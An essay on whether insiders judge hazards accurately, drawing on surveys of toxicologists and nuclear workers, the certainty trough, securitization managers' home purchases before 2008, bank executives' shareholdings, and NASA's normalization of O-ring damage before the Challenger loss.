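Researchers have rarely checked whether experts judge risks more accurately than lay people, which makes it harder for insiders to appeal to their expertise. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine comparisons of the two groups in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (2001) and found little good evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public, or better. The early studies had weak methods, and later ones compared groups that also differed in social and demographic characteristics associated with risk ratings. For example,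 77% of the toxicologists who replied to a survey in Canada were men, and women in the same survey tended to give higher ratings. The choice of hazards also matters. One comparison involving hazardous events in the North Sea found no clear overall difference between experts and non-experts, perhaps because earlier research had concentrated on hazards that already alarmed the public.

The same criticism applies to comparisons between employers, but the mix of men and women can't explain much of the difference in Britain. Women made up 23% of the industry respondents and 38% of the academics. Even if women were 20 percentage points more likely than men to call a hazard a moderate or high risk, their larger share among academics would raise the academics' figure by only 3 points. Academics and industry employees differed by more than 15 points on six of the 29 hazards.

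The toxicologists also disagreed with one another too much for their judgement to serve as a settled standard. In the Canadian and British surveys, they read a summary of four experiments that tested an unnamed chemical on male and female rats and mice, then rated how strong the evidence of cancer was in each. Only eight toxicologists in each country agreed with a US expert panel on all four.

### Nuclear waste and nuclear plants

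*Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) reports a survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear waste. Those at universities or in state and local government saw greater risks in nuclear energy and its waste than those who worked as business consultants, for private research laboratories or for federal organizations. Government scientists were therefore not consistently more worried than industry ones, as they should be if working in industry simply taught people that hazards are small. Life scientists were more worried than physicists, chemists and engineers, but the type of employer mattered independently of field.

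In Lynn's interviews, by contrast, government scientists had been the most protective. The difference may come from what each part of government does. *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, by Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, describes what appears to be the same survey, of members of a national scientific association in Colorado and New Mexico. Both states had large federal facilities that produced or used nuclear materials. A federal scientist there might well work for an organization that made the waste, whereas a government hygienist is more likely to regulate other people's hazards. The survey result fits the idea that a stake in the technology influences scientists' judgement, or that people who are comfortable with the technology choose to work with it. It doesn't fit the idea that private employers have a special influence on judgement.

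Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, who were funded by Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear weapons laboratory, also questioned other groups. Among scientists, 31% saw "extreme" risk or "a lot" of risk in the temporary storage of nuclear waste, compared with 36% of business association members and 59% of the public. Most of the business association members presumably knew much less about radiation than the scientists, yet their answers were similar. People can evidently share scientists' level of concern without knowing as much, perhaps because of their politics or their trust in industry.

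Among people who work in nuclear plants, there is better evidence that knowledge explains lower ratings. At two Swedish plants, 236 employees in ten occupational groups rated the radiation risks of their jobs as about average compared with a range of other risks. Those who knew less about radiation rated the risks higher, while general anxiety made no difference. Lack of knowledge may have caused the higher ratings, but the employees who knew less may also have had jobs that exposed them to more radiation. Some of the temporary workers supplied by outside contractors were less satisfied with the safety measures than the other workers.

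Knowledge explains much less outside the plants. Sjöberg reports that people in the general population who know more about a hazard tend to rate its risk lower, but the correlation is typically only about 0.2. Squaring that correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings that knowledge can account for, about 4%.

Kivimäki and Kalimo (1993), in *Risk perception among nuclear power plant personnel*, found that 428 employees of a nuclear plant rated such plants as safer, and a serious accident as less likely, than the general public did. These ratings are probably sincere, since the employees would be among the first people an accident harmed. But they could still have a motive to believe the plant is safe, because a dangerous plant would threaten their jobs. *Perceived Nuclear Risk, Organizational Commitment, and Appraisals of Management* (1995), which also surveyed 428 nuclear plant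 workers, found that those who trusted top management more also thought nuclear power safer. Few employees can check a reactor's accident probability for themselves, so it would make sense for them to rely on their managers. Employees who already feel safe could also trust their managers more because they credit them for that safety.

### The certainty trough

Mertz, Slovic and Purchase (1998), in *Judgments of Chemical Risks*, surveyed 19 senior managers of a major British chemical company. The managers generally thought the risks from chemicals were quite small, and rated them lower than British toxicologists as a whole did. Their views were close to those of toxicologists in industry and government and unlike those of academics. A survey this small, from one company, can't show what managers elsewhere believe. It does suggest that people who make decisions about chemicals can be at least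 as confident that they are safe as the specialists who test them, so managers may not see the hazard more clearly than their staff.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a pattern of this kind in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. He argued that uncertainty about a technology is high among the people who produce the knowledge about it, because they know how many assumptions went into a figure for a missile's accuracy and which tests went badly. It is also high among people who distrust the institutions behind the technology or favour a competing one. It is lowest among people who are committed to the technology and use the knowledge without producing it, such as officials who run a missile programme and receive the finished figure. MacKenzie called this the certainty trough, because uncertainty dips at this last group when it is plotted against distance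 from the source of the knowledge.

Lost information can explain part of the trough without any motive. An engineer's report may list twelve reservations, the summary for her director may keep two, and the slide for the board may show only the final number. But lost information can't explain why critics on the far side of the trough, who also see only that number, doubt it strongly. Among people who see only the number, commitment seems to decide whether they take it at face value.

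MacKenzie's trough describes where confidence tends to be highest, but there are exceptions. Myanna Lahsen interviewed and observed climate modellers for *Seductive Simulations?* (2005). She found that they were sometimes less able to identify their models' faults than some of the scientists who used them, and that the line between producers and users was often hard to draw. People who spend years building a model can learn its weaknesses closely, but they can also gain a stake in it. A safety survey after the 2005 explosion at the Texas City oil refinery fitted MacKenzie's pattern better, because managers were more positive than the people who operated and maintained the equipment.

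The trough is a reason for anyone assessing a hazard to treat "insiders" as more than one group. A chief executive's confidence may add nothing to the engineers' evidence and may not reflect their doubts.

### Who takes the job

Several findings suggest that part of the affiliation effect exists before anyone is hired. British academics and industry toxicologists differed most on six hazards: alcoholic drinks, prescription drugs, non-prescription drugs, chemical pollution at work, sunbathing and nuclear reactors. A toxicologist at a drug or chemical company has an obvious stake in medicines and workplace chemicals, but no obvious reason to play down the risk of sunbathing.

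Similarly, 82% of Lynn's industry scientists agreed that events such as the Three Mile Island reactor accident had made the risks of advanced technology seem greater than they are, although these scientists specialized in workplace health. In the Canadian survey, toxicologists who rated the risk from nuclear power plants as high also tended to give high ratings to chemical pollution and even street drugs. People seem to differ in how dangerous they find the world in general, and those who find it less dangerous may be more willing to work for a chemical company. Motivated reasoning could still play some part, since an employee who has to defend one product may come to believe that the public worries too much about everything.

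The most direct evidence of selection comes from Swedish students aged 18 and 19. Sjöberg describes a study in which he and Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg compared students in different school programmes. Those preparing for university courses in science and technology were much less concerned about nuclear risks than the others, a larger difference than that between men and women. Few if any could have had a career to protect, and they had not yet acquired expert knowledge. However, they had presumably learned more science than the other students, and most would never work in a nuclear plant.

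People also choose jobs according to how much they mind doing harm. In *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (2020), Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber used labour-market records to show that work people regard as immoral tends to pay more. They then confirmed in a laboratory labour market that the immorality of the work itself raised wages. Participants who minded immoral acts least were more likely to end up doing the immoral work, and they also had a relative preference for such work outside the laboratory.

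These findings concern willingness to do harm, which is different from a belief that harm is unlikely, though either can lead someone to take a hazardous job. Suppose a hazardous plant pays 10,000 a year more than a safe one. A recruit who puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1%, and would pay 2 million to avoid having contributed to one, turns the job down because the expected burden is worth 20,000 a year to him. Someone with the same conscience who puts the chance at 0.1% accepts, because the burden is worth only 2,000. Someone who puts the chance at 1% but would pay only 500,000 also accepts, because his burden is worth 5,000. The plant therefore fills up with people who see little danger and people who aren't much troubled by it, but only the first group would give low estimates in an honest survey.

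If the plant raises its premium to 25,000, the worried recruit will accept too. Higher pay therefore weakens selection by belief and brings in people who have to justify to themselves taking a job that worries them. They would benefit most from motivated reasoning, since a lower estimate of the risk would let them keep both the salary and a clear conscience.

None of these surveys followed the same people from before they joined an industry, and no such study of a hazardous industry appears to exist, though one would not be hard to design. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 4, students who later join chemical companies rate chemical risks at 2.3 on average, and their classmates rate them at 2.5. Ten years later the averages are 1.9 and 2.4. The gap has grown from 0.2 to 0.5, so selection could account for 0.2 and something that happened during those ten years for the other 0.3. To separate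 the effects of knowledge and motive, researchers could compare the company employees with graduates who handled the same test data for a regulator. They would also have to track people who left, because a company's average risk rating will fall as worried employees resign, even if nobody there changes their mind.

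## What mortgage financiers believed before 2008

Many mortgage insiders bought houses and held their employers' shares during the American housing boom of the early 2000s, and public records show when. These records are better evidence of what insiders believed than survey answers are, because the insiders had their own money at stake, while a toxicologist who fills in a survey loses nothing by giving a wrong answer.

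These insiders worked in securitization, the business of turning home loans into investments. Many of the loans were subprime, meaning the borrowers had poor credit histories. A lender sold its mortgages to an investment bank, which pooled a couple of thousand of them and sold investors slices of the repayments. Losses hit the lowest-rated slices first and the top-rated slices last. Middle managers bought and sold these slices, and were largely responsible for estimating what each one was worth and how likely the loans were to default together. Their firms earned fees on each deal they put together, whether or not the borrowers later repaid, and the managers received large bonuses during the boom.

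House prices in 20 large metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell more than 30% by 2011. Mortgage losses set off the largest financial crisis in decades.

### Two accounts of the crisis

Many people think managers in mortgage finance knew the loans were bad and sold them anyway because somebody else would bear the loss. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission wrote in 2011 that "Alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions". Lawsuits also uncovered emails in which people who put mortgage deals together called them garbage. If this account is right, the industry publicly expressed confidence it didn't have for strategic reasons.

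In *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012), Foote, Gerardi and Willen argue that borrowers, bankers and investors all believed house prices would keep rising. They reject the "inside job" story, in which financial insiders deceived borrowers and investors. To anyone who expected prices to keep rising, even a loan to an unreliable borrower looked safe, because the house would be worth more than the debt if he stopped paying.

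Public statements are not enough to establish what mortgage financiers believed. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano, an executive at the insurer AIG, said on an earnings call that he could hardly imagine a realistic scenario in which the company would lose a dollar on its mortgage deals. He might have said this because he believed it or because he wanted to hold up the share price.

### What the managers did with their own homes

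In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) looked for evidence of what mortgage financiers believed in how they handled their own homes. A home is a large part of most families' wealth, and no one receives a bonus for buying one at the wrong time. A manager who expected a crash therefore had a strong financial reason to act on that expectation when buying or selling his own home, whatever he was selling at work.

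"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" drew its sample from the 1,760 people registered for the securitization industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. The study selected names at random, added extra people from the firms most prominent in the crisis, and excluded those who dealt in other kinds of debt, such as credit cards. It went through 613 names to find 400 managers who could be identified in public property records.

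They compared the managers with two groups of 400 people who had no special knowledge of housing. The first group was equity analysts, who study company shares, excluding those who covered homebuilders. These analysts worked for similar firms and also profited from the boom. The second group was lawyers of similar age in the same areas, none of whom specialized in real estate.

Managers who saw the crash coming might have sold homes in 2004–2006. Since nobody can time a crash exactly, they might instead have avoided buying second homes or moving somewhere more expensive. The table shows transactions per 100 homeowners. It counts a sale only if the owner did not soon replace the home.

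| | Securitization managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Sales, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Sales, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Second homes and moves up, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Second homes and moves up, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Second homes and moves up, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The managers sold no more homes than the analysts, and in all three years they bought more than either the analysts or the lawyers. In 2005, after adjustment for age and the number of homes already owned, the managers made 6.8 more purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance, and 3.7 more than the lawyers, a difference that could be due to chance.

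These figures are good evidence that the managers were no more cautious than other people, but weaker evidence that they were more optimistic. The managers were already buying at a higher rate than the analysts in 2002, by a similar margin, before what Cheng and colleagues count as the bubble. Among managers and analysts at the same 19 firms, the gap shrank in 2004–2005 to 2.5 purchases a year per 100 homeowners, well within the range of chance, although it was large in the two years before and the two years after.

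The regional results point more strongly towards optimism. Los Angeles prices rose by over 170% between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by over 40%, while New York's rose by over 110% and fell by over 20%. Managers who recognised the bubble should have been most careful in Southern California. Instead, in 2004–2005 managers there made about 22 more purchases a year per 100 homeowners than analysts in the same region, compared with 5.5 more around New York. The Californian comparison rests on only 52 people, and the managers' lead over Californian lawyers was much smaller and could be due to chance. But Cheng and colleagues also found that managers in Southern California bought more second homes than managers in New York.

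The researchers compared each person's housing returns from 2000 to 2010 with what they would have earned by keeping the homes they started with. All three groups would have done better by not trading. Trading lowered the managers' returns by 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts'. The 161 managers whose firms issued the securities should have been better placed to know if they were bad than the 239 whose firms invested in them, yet the issuers' trades in their own homes did 6 points worse than the investors'. People at the firms whose shares fell furthest in the crisis also did worse than people at the firms that came through best.

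### Does buying a house show what someone believes?

People also buy houses to live in. Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* lists investors who famously bet against the mortgage market but bought expensive homes anyway. The hedge fund manager John Paulson paid nearly $15 million for a Manhattan townhouse in 2004 and $12.8 million for a house in Southampton in 2006. Steve Eisman, also on the list, bought a Park Avenue apartment for nearly $7 million eight months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and later sold it for just over $5 million.

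The townhouse is a poor example because Paulson bought it in 2004, when he may not have expected a crash, and placed his bets in 2006 and 2007. The other purchases show that a pessimist may buy a house, but these pessimists could easily afford the loss. Paulson's bets made $15 billion, so a 30% fall in the value of the Southampton house would have cost him about 0.025% of his winnings. The securitization managers' homes cost about $760,000 on average, so a 30% fall would have cost a manager about $230,000. That is more than the usual 20% deposit and about two-thirds of the average yearly income that managers reported when they bought during the boom.

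The managers' income had risen by 37% since the early 2000s, against 16% for the analysts, and people who suddenly earn more tend to buy bigger houses. But a manager who expected housing to collapse should also have expected to lose his bonus, and probably his job, and so should have bought a house that was modest for his income. Instead, the average price the managers paid rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.4 times their reported income, much as it did for the analysts. In an online appendix, Cheng and colleagues show that managers who lost their jobs in 2007 and 2008 sold homes at a much higher rate than analysts who lost theirs, while managers and analysts who kept their jobs sold at about the same rate. It looks as though the managers had counted on income that then stopped. They also report that the managers' second homes were more often condominiums, which suggests that the managers bought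 some of them to rent out.

The managers also did not arrange to leave lenders with the loss. They borrowed about the same share of the purchase price as the analysts did, and they did not favour states where borrowers can more easily walk away from a mortgage. They could have hedged in ways that property records don't show, such as betting against homebuilders' shares, but such bets are expensive and track the value of a particular house poorly.

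The managers' house purchases may not show what they thought of subprime loans, because they were not subprime borrowers and did not buy in the neighbourhoods where such borrowers lived. In *What the Bankers Knew*, from the Tuck School of Business, Cheng suggests that bankers may have known about trouble in subprime securities and still missed the wider crash. That would explain how someone could call a deal garbage and make an offer on a beach house in the same week. Some of them joked about a bubble. A 2013 draft by Cheng and colleagues mentions a 2005 parody of the song "Ice Ice Baby", later evidence in a lawsuit, in which a trader urged colleagues to keep producing deals "even if the housing bubble looms". The house purchases count against the claim that the managers foresaw a general collapse, but they don't clear anyone of knowingly selling bad loans.

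### What the analysts wrote down

Internal forecasts show more precisely where the error was. In August 2005, Lehman Brothers analysts estimated how much a pool of new subprime loans would lose under five assumptions about house prices. Foote and colleagues reproduce the estimates and the probability the analysts gave each assumption.

Lehman's analysts gave the three most favourable scenarios a combined probability of 80%, with implied losses of between 1% and 6%. They gave a 15% probability to a "pessimistic" scenario, in which prices stopped rising and the implied loss was 11.1%, and a 5% probability to a "meltdown", in which prices fell by 5% a year and the implied loss was 17.1%. They wrote that the pessimistic scenario would wipe out the lowest-rated slices, and that a meltdown would bring massive losses on everything except the highest-rated ones. By Lehman's figures, someone who bought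 the lowest-rated slices had a one in five chance of losing the money.

The loss estimates held up well. Prices fell by more than the meltdown scenario assumed, and by 2012 the forecast loss on similar loans was about 22%. Analysts at JPMorgan and the Swiss bank UBS also worked out how closely losses would depend on house prices. But analysts underestimated how likely prices were to fall. After inflation, American house prices had grown by less than 1% a year between 1890 and 2004, yet Lehman gave a 30% probability to growth of at least 8% a year for several years. JPMorgan's analysts were still forecasting a quick recovery well into 2007.

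The long public record of slow growth in house prices is better evidence than the crash that the forecasts were too optimistic, because a crash could have happened even if its probability really was 5%. Paulson's team, which had never traded mortgages before, noticed that prices had risen by 1.4% a year after inflation from 1975 to 2000 and by over 7% a year in the next five years. They concluded that prices would have to fall by almost 40% to return to the old trend.

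Motivated reasoning would have had more room to distort analysts' estimates of the probability of a nationwide fall in house prices than their estimates of the resulting losses. Analysts could check their loss estimates against thousands of past loans, but they had no recent example of a nationwide fall.

The same weakness did more damage in collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which banks built by pooling the lower-rated slices of many mortgage securities. CDO analysts looked at how often such slices had failed together in the past, which was rarely, because house prices had not fallen nationwide in the period their data covered. Meanwhile, mortgage analysts at UBS were publishing reports showing that even a small fall in prices would wipe out those slices, while the bank was both issuing CDOs and investing heavily in them. Investors lost money on about 90% of the top-rated CDO securities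 issued in 2006, but on less than 10% of the top-rated securities backed directly by mortgages. Foote and colleagues suspect that employees who saw the danger had no incentive to speak up, or that nobody listened to them. Either would be a failure of the organization, and could have happened even if every individual was sincere.

### A sincere mistake or a motivated one

Even if the managers sincerely expected house prices to hold up, wishful thinking may not have been the reason. Academic economists, who had no bonuses at stake, also disagreed about whether prices were too high. Cheng and colleagues accept that someone who weighed all the available information rationally might still have missed the bubble, and that their tests can't show why the managers missed it.

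People seem to have been more optimistic when they had more at stake, which suggests a motive. Managers who issued the securities did worse with their own homes than managers who invested in those securities, and people at the most exposed firms did worst. Bénabou's model of denial spreading among colleagues would predict this. But the same pattern would appear if people who were bullish about housing preferred to work for the firms that bet most heavily on it. The records run from 2000 to 2010, so researchers could in principle try to separate the two explanations by looking at how people's home purchases changed after they moved between firms with different exposure to housing.

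Outsiders like Paulson made the most money from the crash, which also fits the idea that a financial stake clouded the insiders' judgement. But this is weak evidence, because Paulson and the others who guessed right became famous for it, and a great many outsiders bought houses or mortgage securities and guessed wrong.

### What the executives lost and what they kept

Bank chief executives had far more money at stake than their middle managers. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) studied the chief executives of 95 American banks. At the end of 2006, the median chief held shares and options worth more than eight times his total pay for that year. Over the next two years, more than three-quarters of the chiefs reported no share sales, and the researchers found no case of a chief hedging against a fall. The average chief lost $31.5 million on his shares,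 about half their value, and the median loss was $5.1 million.

Banks whose chief executives stood to gain or lose more from the share price did not do better in the crisis, and some evidence suggests they did worse. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that these executives took risks they thought would benefit shareholders and did not expect such bad results.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, object that counting only such losses ignores what executives had already taken home. They added up the payments, in January 2009 dollars, to the top five executives at Lehman Brothers and at Bear Stearns, an investment bank that collapsed six months before Lehman.

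| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | Over $300 million | Over $150 million |
| Sales of shares and options, 2000–2008 | About $1.1 billion | About $850 million |
| Total taken out | About $1.4 billion | About $1 billion |
| Value of holdings at the start of 2000 | About $800 million | About $600 million |

Bear Stearns's chief executive until January 2008 received $61 million for shares that had been worth $963 million at their peak. But each executive team as a whole still made a large net gain over the period, and nobody had to give back a bonus when the profits behind it disappeared.

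The two studies' figures can both be right, because one counts from the end of 2006 and the other from 2000. Bebchuk and colleagues also accept that executives who kept so many shares can't have anticipated the collapse. Their argument is about incentives. An executive might earn an extra $20 million a year in cash from a strategy that carries a 10% yearly chance of wiping out $100 million of shares he still owns. His expected loss is $10 million a year, so he gains by continuing even if he estimates the risk correctly. But if he saw the risk, he would do even better by selling the shares. The executives in these studies took out enough cash to have a reason to gamble whatever they believed, but the shares they kept suggest that they underestimated the danger.

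Keeping company shares is weaker evidence of belief than buying a house. A chief executive who sells off his shares alarms investors, looks disloyal and may face a lawsuit for insider trading, so he might keep them despite his doubts. His decision whether to buy a second home sends no such signal.

### When being wrong is expensive

A survey can't show whether people would still believe something if being wrong cost them a lot, and laboratory experiments rarely have the budget to test this. The debaters who talked themselves into their assigned side could win at most 50 euros for accuracy. Securitization managers could lose months of income on a house, as well as their jobs, but they were not noticeably more careful than lawyers. If their optimism was motivated, it persisted despite a possible loss thousands of times larger than the debaters' prize.

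Paying people for loan volume may still have done harm, as the experiment with Indian loan officers suggests. Several studies that Cheng and colleagues cite found that securitization made lenders less careful about whom they lent to. That carelessness would have seemed harmless to anyone who believed house prices would keep rising.

After the crisis, Congress tried to make lenders cautious again by requiring them to keep 5% of the risk on certain mortgages. Foote and colleagues calculated what the rule would have done in 2006 and 2007, when lenders made $791 billion of subprime loans. Lenders would have had to keep about $40 billion of those loans, and at a loss rate of 35% they would have lost about $14 billion. Without any such rule, at least eight financial firms each lost more than that on mortgages. The rule could still have restrained some lenders, since the firms that made the worst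 loans may not always have been the ones left holding them. But several of the largest banks had already chosen to keep more risk than the law would have required, because they did not expect to lose money on it.

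## How repeated success makes warning signs look normal

Mortgage analysts had no recent example of a nationwide fall in house prices, and they underestimated how likely one was. People who run a dangerous machine can likewise underestimate the risk of failure, because a machine that will eventually fail may work many times first. Warning signs, such as a leak or a scorched part, often appear in the meantime. If nothing bad follows, people may come to see them as ordinary. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this the normalization of deviance. Her example was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing the seven people on board.

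### The seals on the shuttle's boosters

Two solid-fuel rocket boosters helped lift the shuttle off the ground. A contractor, Morton Thiokol, built them in segments for NASA, the US space agency. At each joint between segments, two rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping, the second as a backup to the first. The designers did not expect hot gas to reach either ring.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported that the booster joints opened slightly under pressure in a 1977 test, although Thiokol had predicted that they would close. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol did not think the movement would cause significant problems. By the end of 1982 Marshall had officially accepted that the second ring in each joint might not work as a backup to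 the first, and in March 1983 NASA waived its rule requiring a backup. Many managers still assumed that there would usually be one.

The table shows what engineers found after four of the flights, and how NASA and Thiokol responded.

| Launch | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight |
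| February 1984 | Primary rings had eroded at two joints | Analysis put the most erosion possible at 0.090 inches, and a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing, so flights could continue |
| January 1985, the coldest launch so far | Gas had blown past primary rings, and a secondary ring showed the effect of heat | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
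| April 1985 | A primary ring near the nozzle had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the secondary ring had eroded too | NASA blamed a weak leak test and adopted a stronger one |

Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, describes a repeating sequence. An anomaly appeared, and NASA at first treated it as an increased risk. Engineers analysed it, found a cause and concluded that the risk was acceptable. NASA made that conclusion official and launched again. When the next anomaly appeared, the engineers compared it with what they had accepted the last time, and no longer with the original design, which allowed for no damage.

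The damage from April 1985 should have broken this sequence, because the ring had lost nearly twice as much rubber as the analysis said was possible. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal requirement to deal with the problem before flying, but then waived it for six flights in a row. The constraint covered only the joint near the nozzle. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, later suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis had failed there, he should have suspected it at the other joints too. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem, although nobody had fixed it. One of Thiokol's engineers told the commission he had made the request "because I was asked to do it".

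Each decision had looked reasonable to the people making it. Vaughan points out that engineers expected some damage, because the shuttle was a new design that NASA repaired and reused. The booster damage appeared on some flights and not others, and each time the engineers could find what seemed to be a local cause. If it had all appeared at once, they would probably have taken it more seriously.

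One cause of the damage was a safety check to test whether the rings had sealed. Technicians pumped air into the joint, and at higher pressures this blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. Damage appeared at the joints between segments on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the flights after NASA raised the test pressure there. Both organizations knew about this side effect and accepted it because they wanted to be sure that the rings had sealed.

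On the evening before Challenger's launch, the forecast was for unprecedented cold, and Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting. In a teleconference that night, managers compared the temperatures of the earlier flights that had come back with damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. They left out the undamaged flights, which would have shown that damage was more common in the cold. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage in the joints between booster segments, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest only about once in 300 times. Challenger launched with its joints at 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight.

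### Whether the managers knowingly gambled

Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers that night, after NASA managers had harshly criticised the engineers' analysis. Many people concluded that both groups of managers had knowingly risked seven lives to stay on schedule.

Vaughan rejected this view after working through an archive of more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents. She found that the managers had followed NASA's rules when they took the actions that the presidential commission described as violations. Engineers and managers had recommended the earlier flights together, so the managers were relying on a judgement that the engineers had helped to make. Even that night, all but one of the Thiokol engineers left the teleconference expecting further damage to the rings but no catastrophe. Vaughan argues that pressure to keep flying affected engineers and managers alike, by shaping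 what seemed reasonable before anyone consciously weighed safety against the schedule. This is close to motivated reasoning, although she attributes it more to the group's habits than to anyone's wishes.

In *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision* (1997), the sociologist Peter Meiksins finds most of this persuasive but objects that people can follow every rule and still act in bad faith. He also notes that Vaughan had relatively limited access to events at Thiokol, where concern may have been greater than it appeared. Thiokol's own papers give this some support. Six months before the accident, its engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that if the April failure happened at a joint between segments, the result could be "loss of human life". Another engineer, Robert Ebeling, told colleagues that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had solved the problem. He later said he had unfortunately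 not told "the right people". So at least some insiders never came to see the damage as normal, even if their organizations did.

Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, is much more hostile. He argues that "mistake" is the wrong word for a choice that NASA could have avoided at several points. NASA cut spending on safety testing, chose Thiokol although its engineering design had ranked last of four, and did not tell the astronauts that engineers objected to the launch. The ranking is less damning than it sounds, because Thiokol tied for second once the selection board included manufacturing and management, but Allinson's main point still holds. He and Vaughan are partly answering different questions, since a manager can sincerely believe that a launch is safe and still deserve blame for forming that belief carelessly.

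### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, reports in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that people at NASA put the chance of losing the shuttle on a flight anywhere from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and management gave the lowest. If management was right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

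The engineers did not all agree. Feynman collected four estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would fail on a mission.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The manufacturer's engineers were therefore more than 30 times as optimistic as NASA's, a gap that recalls the differences between employers among toxicologists.

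Management's estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure did not come from the record of earlier rockets. Of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets flown, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that with special care a failure rate slightly better than 1 in 100 might be possible. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that with people on board the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Allinson says NASA's assessors began with words and converted them into numbers, so "remote" became 1 in 100,000.

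Feynman saw two possible reasons for management's confidence. NASA may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect its funding, or the managers may have believed their own figure because they had lost touch with their engineers. Some evidence supports the second explanation. After the cold flight of January 1985, an 18-page briefing at Marshall included a warning that low temperature made leaks past the O-rings more likely. By the time the issue reached the top-level review, only one page remained, with no mention of temperature. NASA also put a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, on Challenger's crew to publicize the programme, which suggests that its leaders did not expect a disaster.

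They may have taken comfort from the shuttle's record of 24 flights without a loss. That record was much weaker evidence than it seemed. If every flight has the same chance of failure, then

chance of 24 successes = (1 − failure rate)²⁴

The chance of 24 successful flights in a row is 79% at the engineers' failure rate of 1 in 100 and almost 100% at the managers' rate of 1 in 100,000, so the successes were only about 1.27 times as likely if the managers were right. Someone who at first gave each figure a 50% chance of being right should have ended up giving the managers' figure only 56%. It would take about 300 successful flights in a row to favour the managers' figure by 20 to 1. Even a failure rate of 12% would produce 24 successes in a row about one time in 20, so the record could not confidently rule that out either.

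The loss of the 25th shuttle flight was 1,000 times as likely at the engineers' estimated failure rate as at management's. Including the 24 safe flights before it lowers that ratio to nearly 800. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, two of its 135 flights had ended in the loss of the vehicle, or about 1 in 68.

Managers were also reassured by how far the O-rings were from burning through. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in an experiment, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the eroded ring to a bridge beam cracked a third of the way through. A safety factor is meant to cover unexpected loads on a sound structure, and a beam that cracks under its expected load is not sound.

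He found that NASA had also relaxed its standards for the main engines. The original rule was that two sample engines must each run without failure for twice as long as the period NASA wanted to certify. NASA later applied the rule to parts instead of whole engines. After turbine blades in one pump cracked at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at exactly 1,375 seconds, about twice what the old rule would have suggested. It then stopped counting cracks as failures unless the blade broke completely, and by that definition no engine had failed.

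Each of these changes made it easier to keep flying, which suggests a motive by Bénabou and Tirole's test. But Feynman was looking for loosened standards, and he also found engineers who paid close attention to faults. Of about 16 serious engine failures, 13 occurred in the first half of the engines' total running time, and the engineers seemed to have solved many of the problems that caused them.

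### When people count a near miss as a success

Feynman compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Each flight with a scorched O-ring was a near miss, meaning it could have ended in disaster and by luck did not. It should have made people more worried.

Suppose a sound design scorches a seal on 1 flight in 100 and never loses a vehicle. A faulty design scorches a seal on 1 flight in 4, and 1 in 10 of those scorchings destroys the vehicle. If a vehicle returns with a scorched seal, an engineer who examines the seal should raise the odds that the design is faulty by a factor of 22.5, because the chance of this result is 22.5% with the faulty design and 1% with the sound one. But a manager who notes only that the vehicle returned will become slightly more confident that the design is sound, because the chance of a return is 97.5%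 with the faulty design and 100% with the sound one.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people treat near misses as successes. Students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss. They rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and differently after a failure. People who judge a near miss this way will probably not ask what the manager should change.

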